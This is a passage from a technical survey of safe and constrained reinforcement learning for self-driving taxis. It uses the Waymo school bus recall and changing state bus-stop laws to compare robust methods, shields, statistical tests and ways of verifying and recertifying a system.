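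These documents only partly describe how the system works. It detects other road users and predicts what they will do, weighs competing goals such as waiting and clearing the way, and can ask a remote person for advice. Waymo updates the whole fleet through software releases. Neither the school bus recall nor the NTSB's account mentions reinforcement learning, a cost budget or a shield. The case therefore does not test constrained reinforcement learning, but it shows how a repaired rule can fail in use.

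### The recall query

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its first evaluation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal.

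Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this reply but could not verify it. Even if Waymo received no citations, its cars may still have committed violations, because a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, as happened in the first known case of the original fault.

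The query may lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that the rate rose or stayed the same, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. To compare the rates, an outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of stopped school buses the taxis met in each period. NHTSA's summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny.

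## Guarantees that allow for a stated range of change

Each guarantee described so far holds for one environment or one model of it. Some researchers instead state how far the environment may differ from the model, and prove a guarantee for every environment within that range. A taxi operator could then ask whether rain, worn brakes or busier streets fall within it.

### A constraint that must hold in the worst case

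A *robust* constrained decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set*, U, which contains many. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this as every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data. Write R(π, P) and C(π, P) for the expected reward and cost under transition probabilities P. The problem is then to

maximise the lowest R(π, P) over all P in U, subject to C(π, P) ≤ d for every P in U.

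Researchers imagine an adversary who knows the policy and picks the most damaging environment in U. A policy that stays within budget against this adversary stays within budget in every environment in U, including the real one if U contains it. The budget still limits an average, so violations remain possible in each of these environments if the budget is above zero.

A common way to build U is to include every set of probabilities within a distance ρ of the simulator's. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) proves results for three measures of distance. The table shows the highest probability that the adversary can give to an event at a single step when ρ = 0.05, the value used in the paper's main experiments.

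| Measure of distance | Event with a 1% chance in the simulator | Event that never happens in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 6% | 5% |
| KL divergence | 5.5% | 0% |
| Chi-squared | 3.2% | 0% |

With KL divergence or chi-squared, the adversary can make rare events more common but cannot add new ones. If the taxi's brakes never fail in the simulator, they never fail anywhere in U, however large ρ is. Total variation lets the adversary add any new event, including a jump from any position straight into a violation. Ganguly and Ghosh's theorem assumes that some policy meets the constraint on every path the adversary can produce. They concede that under total variation such jumps can mean no policy does, which makes the reward guarantee vacuous.

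The designer also has to specify when the adversary chooses the environment. The adversary may commit to one environment at the start, like a road that stays wet for the whole trip, or choose again at every step, like other drivers who react to the taxi. Ganguly and Ghosh construct a policy that meets its constraint against the first kind of adversary and violates it against the second. Their method assumes the adversary chooses at every step, so its guarantee covers both kinds. The best policy may also depend on how much of the budget is left, so they add the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does.

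With high probability, their method exceeds the worst-case limit by at most a chosen ε. The number of simulator samples in the proof grows with the fifth power of the episode length. For a taxi trip of 12,000 decisions, that factor alone is about 2.5 × 10²⁰. The proof gives an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer samples, but it was tested only on small problems, one of them with six states. In both test environments, only their method still met the constraint after the transition probabilities changed. However, they deliberately set thresholds that policies without a memory of the budget might be unable to meet. In one environment, their method also earned a lower worst-case reward than most of the other methods.

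A wide range can weaken the guarantee. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that its method meets the worst-case constraint up to a tolerance. Part of this tolerance shrinks with more training, but another part is proportional to the size of U and does not shrink. An earlier version of the paper left out the second part, an error discovered through discussion during open peer review.

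In the paper's grid-world test, a robot that had always moved as instructed during training sometimes slipped. An ordinary constrained method learned the shortest route, which risked breaking the constraint on a slippery floor. The robust method stayed within the limit, but the route it learned was longer. In a second test, a simulated car had to respect a speed limit when gravity was 20% stronger than normal, and the robust method incurred much less constraint cost than the ordinary one.

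### A shield built from samples

A shield can also work with a range of probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one for an environment whose probabilities nobody knows. The construction has four steps:

1. Try every action in every state many times in a simulator, and count where each one leads.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for every transition probability.
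3. Work backwards to find β(s), an upper limit on the chance of a violation from state s if the system acts as safely as possible and an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the intervals.
4. Start each episode with a violation budget p, the highest permitted probability of a violation. Allow a choice only if the expected budget after it, in the worst case, is no higher than the present one. The budget assigned to each next state s′ must be at least β(s′).

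In step 3, β(s) is 1 where the system has broken the rule. Elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) ≥ min over actions of ( max over P in U of E[β(s′)] ).

The running budget fixes a weakness of simpler probabilistic shields, which can permit a 10% risk at every step. With p = 10%, the first such risk uses up the whole budget, so the shield blocks the next one.

Suppose an action led to a violation in 3 of 100 samples and the limit is 5%. A shield that relies on the point estimate of 3% allows the action, but the robust shield blocks it because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. After 60 violations in 2,000 samples, the estimate is still 3%, but the interval has narrowed to about 2.3% to 3.8%, so the robust shield also allows the action.

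These intervals would be too narrow for a real shield, because all of them have to be right at once. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide a total error probability of 5% among all the transitions. If they don't know which transitions are possible, they allow for a transition from every state to every other. In their version of the game Pacman, with 4,624 states, that makes more than 21 million possible transitions for each action.

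If every interval contains the true probability, the theorem guarantees that any policy the shield permits breaks the rule with probability at most p. The experiments used intervals with a target confidence of 95%. In four of the six test environments, p was 50%, so even a correct guarantee allowed a violation in half of all episodes. The strictest limit was 1%.

They compared their robust shield with one based on point estimates, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The point-estimate shield often earned a high reward but frequently missed its safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shield met the threshold wherever they could build it. With few samples it earned less, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. As the samples increased, its reward approached that of a shield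 built from the true probabilities.

The safety scores come from only 15 episodes per evaluation. A policy that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would have a 46% chance of completing all 15 without a violation, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a policy stays within a 1% limit. The proof is better evidence, as long as its assumptions hold.

One of these assumptions concerns events that never appeared in the samples. If an event did not occur in 20,000 tries, the 95% interval for its probability still extends to about 0.018%, or once in 5,400 tries. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that sampling alone can't prove an event impossible. They assume either that the designer knows every possible transition or that every possible transition has at least a set minimum probability. The second assumption would be hard to defend for a taxi, since nobody knows how rare the rarest event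 at a school bus stop is.

The intervals also describe uncertainty about one fixed environment. More samples narrow them around the simulator's probabilities, even if the street's probabilities differ. A designer can widen the intervals to allow for a wet road, but samples from a dry simulator don't show how much wider they should be.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the intervals while the policy trains and periodically recompute the shield. They also assume that the environment does not change and that the designer knows which transitions are possible. A strict early shield would stop the system from exploring, so they let random exploratory actions, about 5% of steps, bypass it.

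In a game where a spacecraft-like agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99.2% without a shield. Its average reward was 8.3, compared with 19.9 under a shield that used the true probabilities. In an aircraft simulation with a limit of 5%, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, even though the shield assumed the worst case. Brorholt and colleagues explain that routes the aircraft had already flown often had narrower intervals and so looked safer than unexplored ones, which led the shield to keep it on an imperfect route. For most of that test, no action met the limit, so the shield fell back on the least risky actions available.

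### Shields that infer the conditions

Instead of preparing for every surface at once, a taxi could estimate how slippery the road is and adjust. The adaptive shield that Kwon and colleagues tested on simulated robots does this with a *function encoder*, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks trained in advance on a million recorded steps. They stay fixed during use, and only the weights b change. The system fits the weights to its recent experience, so they compactly describe the current physics. Both the policy and the shield use these weights.

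The shield must also allow for prediction errors. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to bound the next one. It sorts the last t errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 past errors and δ = 2%, this is the 98th. The probability that the next error is no larger than the 98th is at least 98%, however poor the prediction model is.

This guarantee requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. If 99 braking predictions come from dry roads and the hundredth comes from a wet one, the largest error is much more likely to come last, so the 98% no longer holds. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version. It adjusts the bound as new errors arrive, with the aim of keeping the share of misses near δ over time, but the bound may still fail at the first stop on a wet road.

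At each check, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and subtracts a margin for error. It chooses at random among the best actions that remain safe. If none does, it takes the one with the highest safety score. The earlier bound of δ on the average share of steps with violations assumes that a safe action always exists. Without that assumption, Kwon and colleagues prove that the share is at most

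δ + ε(1 − δ),

where ε depends on how often the shield fails to find a safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 10%, the bound is 11.8%. They add that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

Across four tasks and two types of robot, combining the shield with a safety penalty during training gave the most consistent balance of high reward and few violations when the physics fell outside the training range. Either part alone was less consistent. The combination increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%, and the shield's full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps.

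The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors accumulate. That horizon would be far too short for a taxi that needs 2.5 seconds to stop. Inference can also come too late. If the taxi first brakes hard 25 metres from the bus and only then detects that the road is wet, it needs 50 metres to stop. It would have to test its brakes earlier or keep a larger distance until it had identified the surface.

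### A test that can refuse

Another approach puts a statistical test between training and use. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call methods of this type *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure g that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated chance of error δ. For the taxi, g(π) could be C(π) − d. Whenever the algorithm returns a policy, the guarantee concerns this measure:

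P( the algorithm returns a policy with g(π) > 0 ) ≤ δ.

The probability refers to the data the algorithm happens to receive. A typical version uses one part of the data to find a promising policy and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that policy. If it used the same data for both, a policy that did well on those data only by chance could pass. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

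Thomas and colleagues applied the idea to insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients. Their algorithm changed the dosing policy only when the data gave enough confidence that the change would not make low blood sugar more common.

The drawback is that the algorithm may reject an acceptable policy. With d = 0.01 and 95% confidence, even a taxi with a perfect record needs about 300 test trips to pass. With d = 0, no number of test trips is enough to pass a purely statistical test, so a Seldonian algorithm cannot certify the bus rule itself.

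The basic guarantee assumes that the data come from the same conditions as later use. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. It allows each group's share of the population to change within limits the user states, as long as each group stays the same internally. The algorithm tests the worst mixture of groups within those limits.

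A taxi operator could apply the same reasoning to districts. Suppose the data support upper bounds of 0.002 illegal passes per trip in ordinary districts and 0.03 in districts with many schools. If at most 20% of trips will be in school districts, the worst average is

0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.0076,

which is within the budget of 0.01. If the share may reach 40%, the worst average is 0.0132 and the algorithm refuses. The calculation says nothing about a snowy day on which the taxi behaves differently in every district.

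*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) deals with conditions that drift over time. Its method estimates how well a new policy would have performed in each past episode, then fits a trend to these estimates to forecast the policy's future performance. It replaces the user's existing trusted policy only if the new policy's forecast performance is better with sufficient confidence. The method assumes that performance follows a smooth trend of a known form. A sudden change, such as a faulty software release, would break this assumption. The guarantee also compares total performance with that of the trusted policy, so it limits violations only if the performance measure includes them.

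### Can anyone know the range in advance?

Each method needs some information before the taxi goes into service.

| Method | Information needed in advance | Result if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robust constrained process | The size and shape of U | Average cost may exceed the budget |
| Robust shield | Samples that represent the real conditions, and either the possible transitions or a minimum probability | Permitted actions may be riskier than calculated |
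| Adaptive shield | Training data that prepare the prediction model for later conditions | Error bounds may be too narrow, at least at first |
| Seldonian algorithm | Representative data, or limits on how the population or trend can change | A policy that passed the test may exceed its limit |

Researchers disagree about how realistic these assumptions are. The paper on rectified robust policy optimization treats a bound on the size of U as a mild, standard condition. Brorholt and colleagues argue that a designer is much more likely to know which transitions are possible than how probable each one is. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* never violates the constraint, whatever the transition probabilities, if its safety model contains every possible next state and the designer supplies a working fallback controller.

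Kwon and colleagues are more doubtful about fixed ranges. They argue that barrier functions typically require an explicit model or firm bounds on the hidden conditions, so a valid one is hard to learn when the dynamics vary. This supports inferring the conditions during use, but their own method depends on what its training data covered. They recommend treating a shield as one of several layers of protection, testing it under harsher changes, and reporting how often it intervenes.

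There is a good case for relying on these guarantees when the stated range covers a physical quantity. For example, a taxi operator can measure braking on wet roads, set a minimum deceleration of 4 m/s², and keep the taxis parked when ice makes that impossible. The operator then partly enforces the range, and the cars can check that they are within it as they drive.

The Waymo school bus fault came from a software release, so no range of weather, friction or traffic density would have covered it. The remote assistant's wrong answer is easier to include, because a designer could assign human error a probability in the model, but the designer would have to think of it first. For a hard rule, leaving out an event entirely is therefore a more serious problem than setting an interval slightly too narrow, and collecting more data under the old conditions may never reveal the omission.

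## When the rule changes

An uncertainty set covers a range of transition probabilities, but the definition of a violation is the same across the whole set. A new statute can change only the cost function c, without changing the streets, the brakes or the other drivers. The expected cost C(π) then changes too, and widening the range of transition probabilities does not account for this.

The school bus rule is a good example because what it requires of a taxi meeting the bus from the front depends on the state and the date. The table compares four states, using California's statute in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 22454*; New York guidance in Schenectady Schools' *School Bus Stop Law for Motorists*; the Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 7* (2026) and a report on the rule it replaced, WKYT's *New Kentucky law changes bus stop rules for drivers* (2026); and the Georgia Attorney General's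 *Unofficial Opinion U2018-2* (2018).

| State and period | An oncoming driver may pass the flashing bus if the road has |
|---|---|
| California | a division, or at least two lanes each way |
| New York | no exception, even on a divided highway |
| Kentucky, until 14 July 2026 | four or more lanes |
| Kentucky, since 15 July 2026 | an elevated barrier or an unpaved median |
| Georgia, before July 2018 | a grass strip or other physical division |
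| Georgia, July 2018 to February 2019 | a physical division or a centre turn lane |
| Georgia, since 15 February 2019 | a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier |

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed an oncoming bus on a street that the NTSB describes as undivided, with two through-lanes each way. Texas law required the car to stay stopped, but California's exception would have let it drive on. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car applied the wrong state's rule.

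Georgia's turn-lane exception lasted less than eight months, and officials never agreed on what it meant. Counsel for the legislature advised that the dozen added words left the duty to stop in place, but the Attorney General's office concluded the opposite, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

A court can change how a rule applies without changing its text. Minnesota's statute required drivers to stop at least 20 feet from a stopped bus displaying flashing red lights and an "extended" stop-arm. In the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *State of Minnesota v. Allison Lorraine Waln* (2025), a driver approached a stopped bus from the front while its arm was swinging out, which took about two seconds. The truck reached the arm almost exactly when it was fully out and continued past the bus. The court decided that "extended" means fully stretched out. It reversed the conviction because the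 truck was already within 20 feet of the bus when the arm was fully out.

The Minnesota Legislature responded with *Chapter 41* (2026), which removed the arm from the rule. The duty now lasts from when the red lights start flashing until they stop.

### What each design has to redo

To write the Kentucky change as a formula, let o mean that an oncoming bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, f that the road has four or more lanes, and m that an elevated barrier or unpaved median divides the road. As before, p means that the taxi passes the bus, and e means that the duty to wait has ended.

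Old rule: □( (o ∧ ¬f) → (e R ¬p) )

New rule: □( (o ∧ ¬m) → (e R ¬p) )

Only one letter differs, but the work behind it depends on the design.

**A policy trained on a penalty** has learned to drive past oncoming buses on four-lane roads because it incurred no penalty for doing so. The network has no setting for f that an engineer could overwrite, so the engineer has to rewrite the cost function, add medians to the simulator and train again. Retraining can also damage behaviour that was already lawful. *SafeAdapt* (2026) addresses this by listing the safe actions for each state in the original task where some action is unsafe. It then keeps later updates within a region certified against that list. But if the law has changed, the list may include actions that are now illegal, and someone has to correct it first.

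**A policy conditioned on the rule** takes a description of the current law as an extra input, such as a list of the road types on which oncoming traffic must stop. When the law changes, only this input has to change. This works if training covered similar rules and the description can represent medians.

A shield needs the new formula, an abstraction that includes medians, and a recomputed winning region. Compliance does not require changing the policy behind it.

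**A parameterised rule** may need only a new number. Krasowski and Althoff point out that formal traffic rules usually have parameters, which makes them easier to adapt. If Minnesota raised its 20 feet to 30, an engineer could change one value and then check that the taxi can still satisfy all its rules together. The Kentucky change is harder because it replaces one feature of the road with another.

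A company could avoid some of this work by applying the strictest version everywhere. The exceptions in the table allow drivers to pass but do not require it, so a taxi that stops for every oncoming bus obeys the bus rule in all four states. However, drivers behind it on a divided highway may not expect it to stop. The approach also fails if one state requires something that another forbids.

### Policies that take the limit as an input

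Most research on conditioned policies varies the budget d and keeps the definition of cost fixed. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains one policy that adapts to cost limits it has never seen, and derives bounds on how far it can exceed them. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does the same from a fixed set of recorded data, with a penalty weight that adjusts during training.

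*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested how far such a policy can go beyond its data by holding the target reward fixed and varying the target cost. When the target cost rose above the highest cost in the data, a simpler policy that imitated recorded behaviour either incurred much more cost or lost much of its reward, depending on the task. The transformer's cost followed the target and levelled off below it. The test extrapolated to looser limits, whereas a new prohibition makes the law stricter.

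These methods would help if a regulator lowered the violation rate it tolerates, but not with the Kentucky change. Even with a budget of zero, the old policy would pass oncoming buses on four-lane roads, because the old cost function doesn't count that as a violation.

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) allows the constraints to differ between tasks. The learner trains on many tasks, then tries to improve on a new one while using only feasible policies. The new task must come from the same probability distribution as the training tasks. This assumption may be reasonable for robots among differently placed obstacles, but it is hard to defend for legislation. For example, a learner trained on rules about lane counts has no examples of a rule about unpaved medians.

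### Constraints that follow the traffic

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, presents LILAC+, a method that changes the constraints while the system runs. It makes three kinds of adjustment:

- It sets limits, such as the minimum gap to the car in front, according to current and forecast traffic.
- It tightens these limits if conditions are changing faster than the system has recently managed to adapt.
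- It turns the remaining budget into a limit on the next step.

In its simplest form, the limit on the next step is τ = B/N, where B is the remaining budget and N is the number of steps left. If each violation costs 1 and every other step costs 0, τ is below 1 whenever B is smaller than N. The check then blocks every predicted violation, so an average budget becomes a hard rule as long as the software predicts costs correctly and a permitted action exists.

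Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The results are averages over 30 runs from 10 random seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest and earned 8% less reward than the fixed constraints. It read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, an advantage a real car would not have.

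LILAC+ assumes that the goal stays the same and only its implementation changes. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also by Tomashevskiy, makes this explicit for driving. The designer supplies the goal of avoiding collisions, and the system learns how much clearance each situation requires. Someone has to supply the Kentucky rule, because the system could not learn it from any amount of data about clearance. A taxi can pass an oncoming bus with several metres to spare and still break the law.

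### Norms added after training

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a reward model learned from demonstrations and add rules that the demonstrations do not follow. Their software searches for states that break a new rule but still earn a high reward, then places a "patch" around each one. The new reward is

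r₀(s) − λS(s),

where r₀ is the learned reward, λ sets the strength of the correction, and S is between 0 and 1 and shrinks with distance from the patches. The software also keeps the result between zero and a maximum. The learned reward model stays the same, but a policy still has to train on the patched reward.

In one experiment, eight simulated four-legged walkers shared a corridor with two-way traffic. The demonstrations showed no preference for either side. With patches for a keep-right rule, the share of time walkers spent on the right rose from 50% to 98%. Patches for a rule about distance from other walkers reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per walker. But compliance could lower the success rate. At one setting where 96% of movement followed the keep-right rule, no training run reached a 50% success rate.

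The second experiment used a simulated robot called Ant, with limits on speed, tilt and hip movement. About 78% of the states in the training data broke at least one limit, and the robot earned reward for forward progress even while it was breaking them.

| Method | Violation rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 88.4% | 2.89 |
| Patches | 80.2% | 5.22 |
| Fixed penalty, checked at every step | 1.9% | 0.20 |
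| Graded penalty, checked at every step | 1.6% | 1.72 |

The patches barely improved compliance. The fixed penalty nearly eliminated violations, but the robot hardly moved. Malomgré and Simoens call these results exploratory because most runs ended about halfway through the planned training, and they claim no guarantee for any of these methods. The results support checking a legal rule directly when the rule is clear and software can check it with little computation.

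### Why a correct edit can fail

The taxi's sensors may not measure what the new rule depends on. A map with lane counts was enough for Kentucky's old rule, but under the new one the taxi must tell an unpaved median from a painted one. On a four-lane road with a centre turn lane, traffic in all five lanes must now stop, according to the Kentucky Department of Education's *Kentucky School Bus Safety Stop Law*. In Minnesota, under the court's reading, the duty depended on whether the stop-arm had finished moving, which a vision system trained only to detect stop-arms might miss.

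The feasible region may also shrink while a taxi is already on the road. Suppose a taxi in Minnesota is approaching a stopped bus from the opposite direction at 20 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s², when the bus switches on its red lights. The taxi needs 25 metres to brake and must stop 6 metres (20 feet) short of the bus, so it needs 31 metres.

Under the court's reading of the old law, a taxi closer than that could lawfully keep going. It would cover 40 metres in the two seconds before the arm was fully out, so it would already have passed the bus. Under the new law, a taxi between 6 and 31 metres away has no lawful option. (Both sides in the Waln case agreed that a vehicle within 20 feet is no longer "approaching", but the court did not rule on this.)

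To stay out of that zone, the taxi has to react to the amber lights that come on before the red ones. The new law describes the amber lights as a warning. A shield that assumed the red lights could come on at any moment would in effect make the taxi stop for amber, though the statute does not require it.

A rule change may make the old fallback action illegal. Many systems stop when they find no other permitted action. California's new regulations let local emergency officials issue electronic directives to clear driverless vehicles from an emergency zone, according to Assembly Magazine. A taxi inside the zone would violate the directive by stopping where it is. The taxi needs a second fallback that can drive it out, and that manoeuvre needs its own safety check.

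A new value may also have little effect on a machine or be impossible for it to follow. Malomgré and Simoens found that a minimum separation of 0.35 had almost no effect on their walkers, because they covered about that distance between decisions. A value of 0.50 removed two thirds of the collisions. They also note that a walker with only one speed cannot keep its distance in a queue, so they gave theirs a slower speed and the ability to stop.

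The policy may perform badly even if every permitted action is lawful, as happened with the ships when Krasowski and Althoff added verification only after training.

### Who has to notice, and what to certify again

The taxi cannot detect a change in the law from its own records, because its software still counts violations with the old cost function. The operator needs people who follow bills, court decisions and official opinions in every state where its taxis drive, and can tell engineers which formulas are affected.

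The time operators have to adapt to a new rule varies greatly. Kentucky's governor signed the new rule 97 days before it took effect. Minnesota's governor signed on Friday 27 March 2026, and the law took effect the next day, which left less than three days before school on Monday. Waymo took twelve days to roll out its school bus fix in November 2025, not counting the time to find the fault and write the fix. An operator that began work only when Minnesota's governor signed would probably have had to keep its cars away from school buses until the update was ready. A court decision may give no notice. The Waln ruling determined what the law had required on a drive almost eighteen months earlier.

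California's deployment rules show what recertification can involve. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case (a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe) and at least 50,000 autonomous test miles for an ordinary car's first permit. A manufacturer that applies to amend its operating parameters must update the safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. It must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions they were designed for. If those conditions include a geographical boundary, this restriction should prevent a car from applying one state's rules in another.

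An amended bus rule may make part of the safety case out of date even if the permitted roads, speeds and weather stay the same. Which parts need rechecking depends on the design.

| Design | What to certify again |
|---|---|
| Policy trained on a penalty | The new cost function and the whole retrained policy, including its compliance with rules that did not change |
| Policy conditioned on the rule | Its behaviour with the new input, and whether training covered rules of that kind |
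| Shield | The formula, the model, any new sensor inputs, the fallback and the recomputed set of permitted actions |
| Parameterised rule | The new value, the fallback and whether the taxi can still satisfy all its rules together |

An operator can reuse recordings of old trips by applying the new cost function to them, to measure how often the taxi did what the law now forbids. The operator can't learn from these recordings how the updated taxi behaves, because its new decisions lead to situations that they don't contain.

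## What verification and testing can certify

An operator who has to recertify a taxi after a rule change needs to know what a certificate contains. Proofs and statistical tests use different methods, but both support statements of the same form. This policy, in this model, satisfies this specification with at least this probability, and we can be this confident in the evidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write the first four parts as

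(M, π) ⊨ P≥λ(φ),

where ⊨ means "satisfies".

| Part | Meaning | Example for the bus rule |
|---|---|---|
| π | Policy | One release of the taxi's software, including any shield |
| M | Model, or test conditions | Streets with stopped buses, and brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s² |
| φ | Specification | □( b → (e R ¬p) ) |
| λ | Share of runs that must comply | 99.9% of trips |
| 1 − α | Confidence | 95%, because the evidence comes from a limited sample |

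λ concerns future trips, so a taxi with this certificate may still break the rule on one trip in a thousand, whereas a hard rule requires λ = 1. α is the highest chance that unlucky data lead the procedure to approve a taxi that breaks the rule more often than λ allows. For a proof in a fully known model, α = 0.

A change to the policy π, the environment model M or the specification φ calls for a new certificate. A software update changes π, a wet road can require a different M, and Kentucky's amendment changed φ.

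### Calculating the probability of a violation

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability that a finished policy will break a rule in a given model. The software combines the model, the policy and the rule's automaton into one system of states, then solves an equation for each state.

Suppose a taxi is waiting behind a stopped bus. In each second, the bus ends the wait by moving off with probability 5%, and the taxi wrongly drives past with probability 0.01%. Otherwise the wait continues. The probability x that the wait ends in a violation satisfies

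x = 0.0001 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.9499 × x,

so x is about 0.002, or one wait in 500. If buses stop for twice as long on average, x rises to about 0.004. A limit of 0.3% per wait would hold in the first model and fail in the second, although the policy is the same.

A designer can also propose an upper bound β(s) on the probability of a violation from each state and check it, without solving the equations. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses a bound of this kind. β must again be 1 wherever the rule is broken, and everywhere else it must be at least as high as its own average value one step later. For the waiting taxi, β = 0.002 passes because the average after one step is 0.0019998, but β = 0.001 fails because the average would be about 0.00105.

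The check works because the average of β over all possible runs cannot rise. Every run that breaks the rule reaches β = 1, so if more than 0.2% of runs broke it, the average would exceed its starting value of 0.002. Anyone can check such a bound without trusting the software that found it.

Both methods have to cover every state of the model. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states, and each additional variable of this kind multiplies that number by ten. Designers therefore check simplified models with few variables, and these models cannot include raw camera images.

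### Proofs about neural networks

Neural-network verification usually checks one decision at a time. A proof must show that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range, while testing can cover only some of those inputs.

Consider a tiny network that takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x), and outputs u + v. A verifier could prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 as follows:

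1. Bound each unit. Both u and v lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose.
2. Split the inputs in two. If x is at least 0, then v = 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is below 0, then u = 0 and the output is again at most 1.
3. Both halves meet the limit, so the proof is complete.

The verifier can disprove a false property by finding one input that breaks the limit. Each unit in a large network may double the number of cases to check, so the verifier may run out of time before reaching an answer.

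In 2017, researchers applied verification to the networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the field's annual competition, which still uses these networks as a benchmark. The table compares the ACAS Xu networks with three other benchmarks.

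| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable over a range of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Cersyve, nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The safe set contains no violations, and the system never leaves it |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
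| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label stays the same if some or all pixels change slightly |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it guarantees. Some VGG16 properties cover only changes to a single pixel of a single image. The transformers have only two or three layers, because larger ones are so hard to verify. Cersyve, which has the smallest networks in the table, comes closest to a hard rule because its property covers every state in a bounded region and implies that the system stays safe from then on.

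Cameras pose a further problem because nobody can define "every image of a school bus with flashing lights" as a range of pixel values. Another benchmark in the competition avoids this by using a network that turns five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead, into a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier must prove that the estimate is close to the distance given to the first network for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. The proof covers only images the first network can produce, which may not include images taken in low sun through a dirty lens.

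The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. To build a harder benchmark, one of the organisers gave the same tool 60,000 questions about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 5% undecided overall and 14% undecided for one network. Another network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% of the images that the label was correct and would stay the same after tiny pixel changes.

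Eight of the 13 verification tools in the main track gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result close to the limit can depend on which software runs the network. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to supply proofs of the properties they report as verified.

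### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

*Reachability analysis* extends such proofs to sequences of decisions. It starts from a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets includes a violation, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

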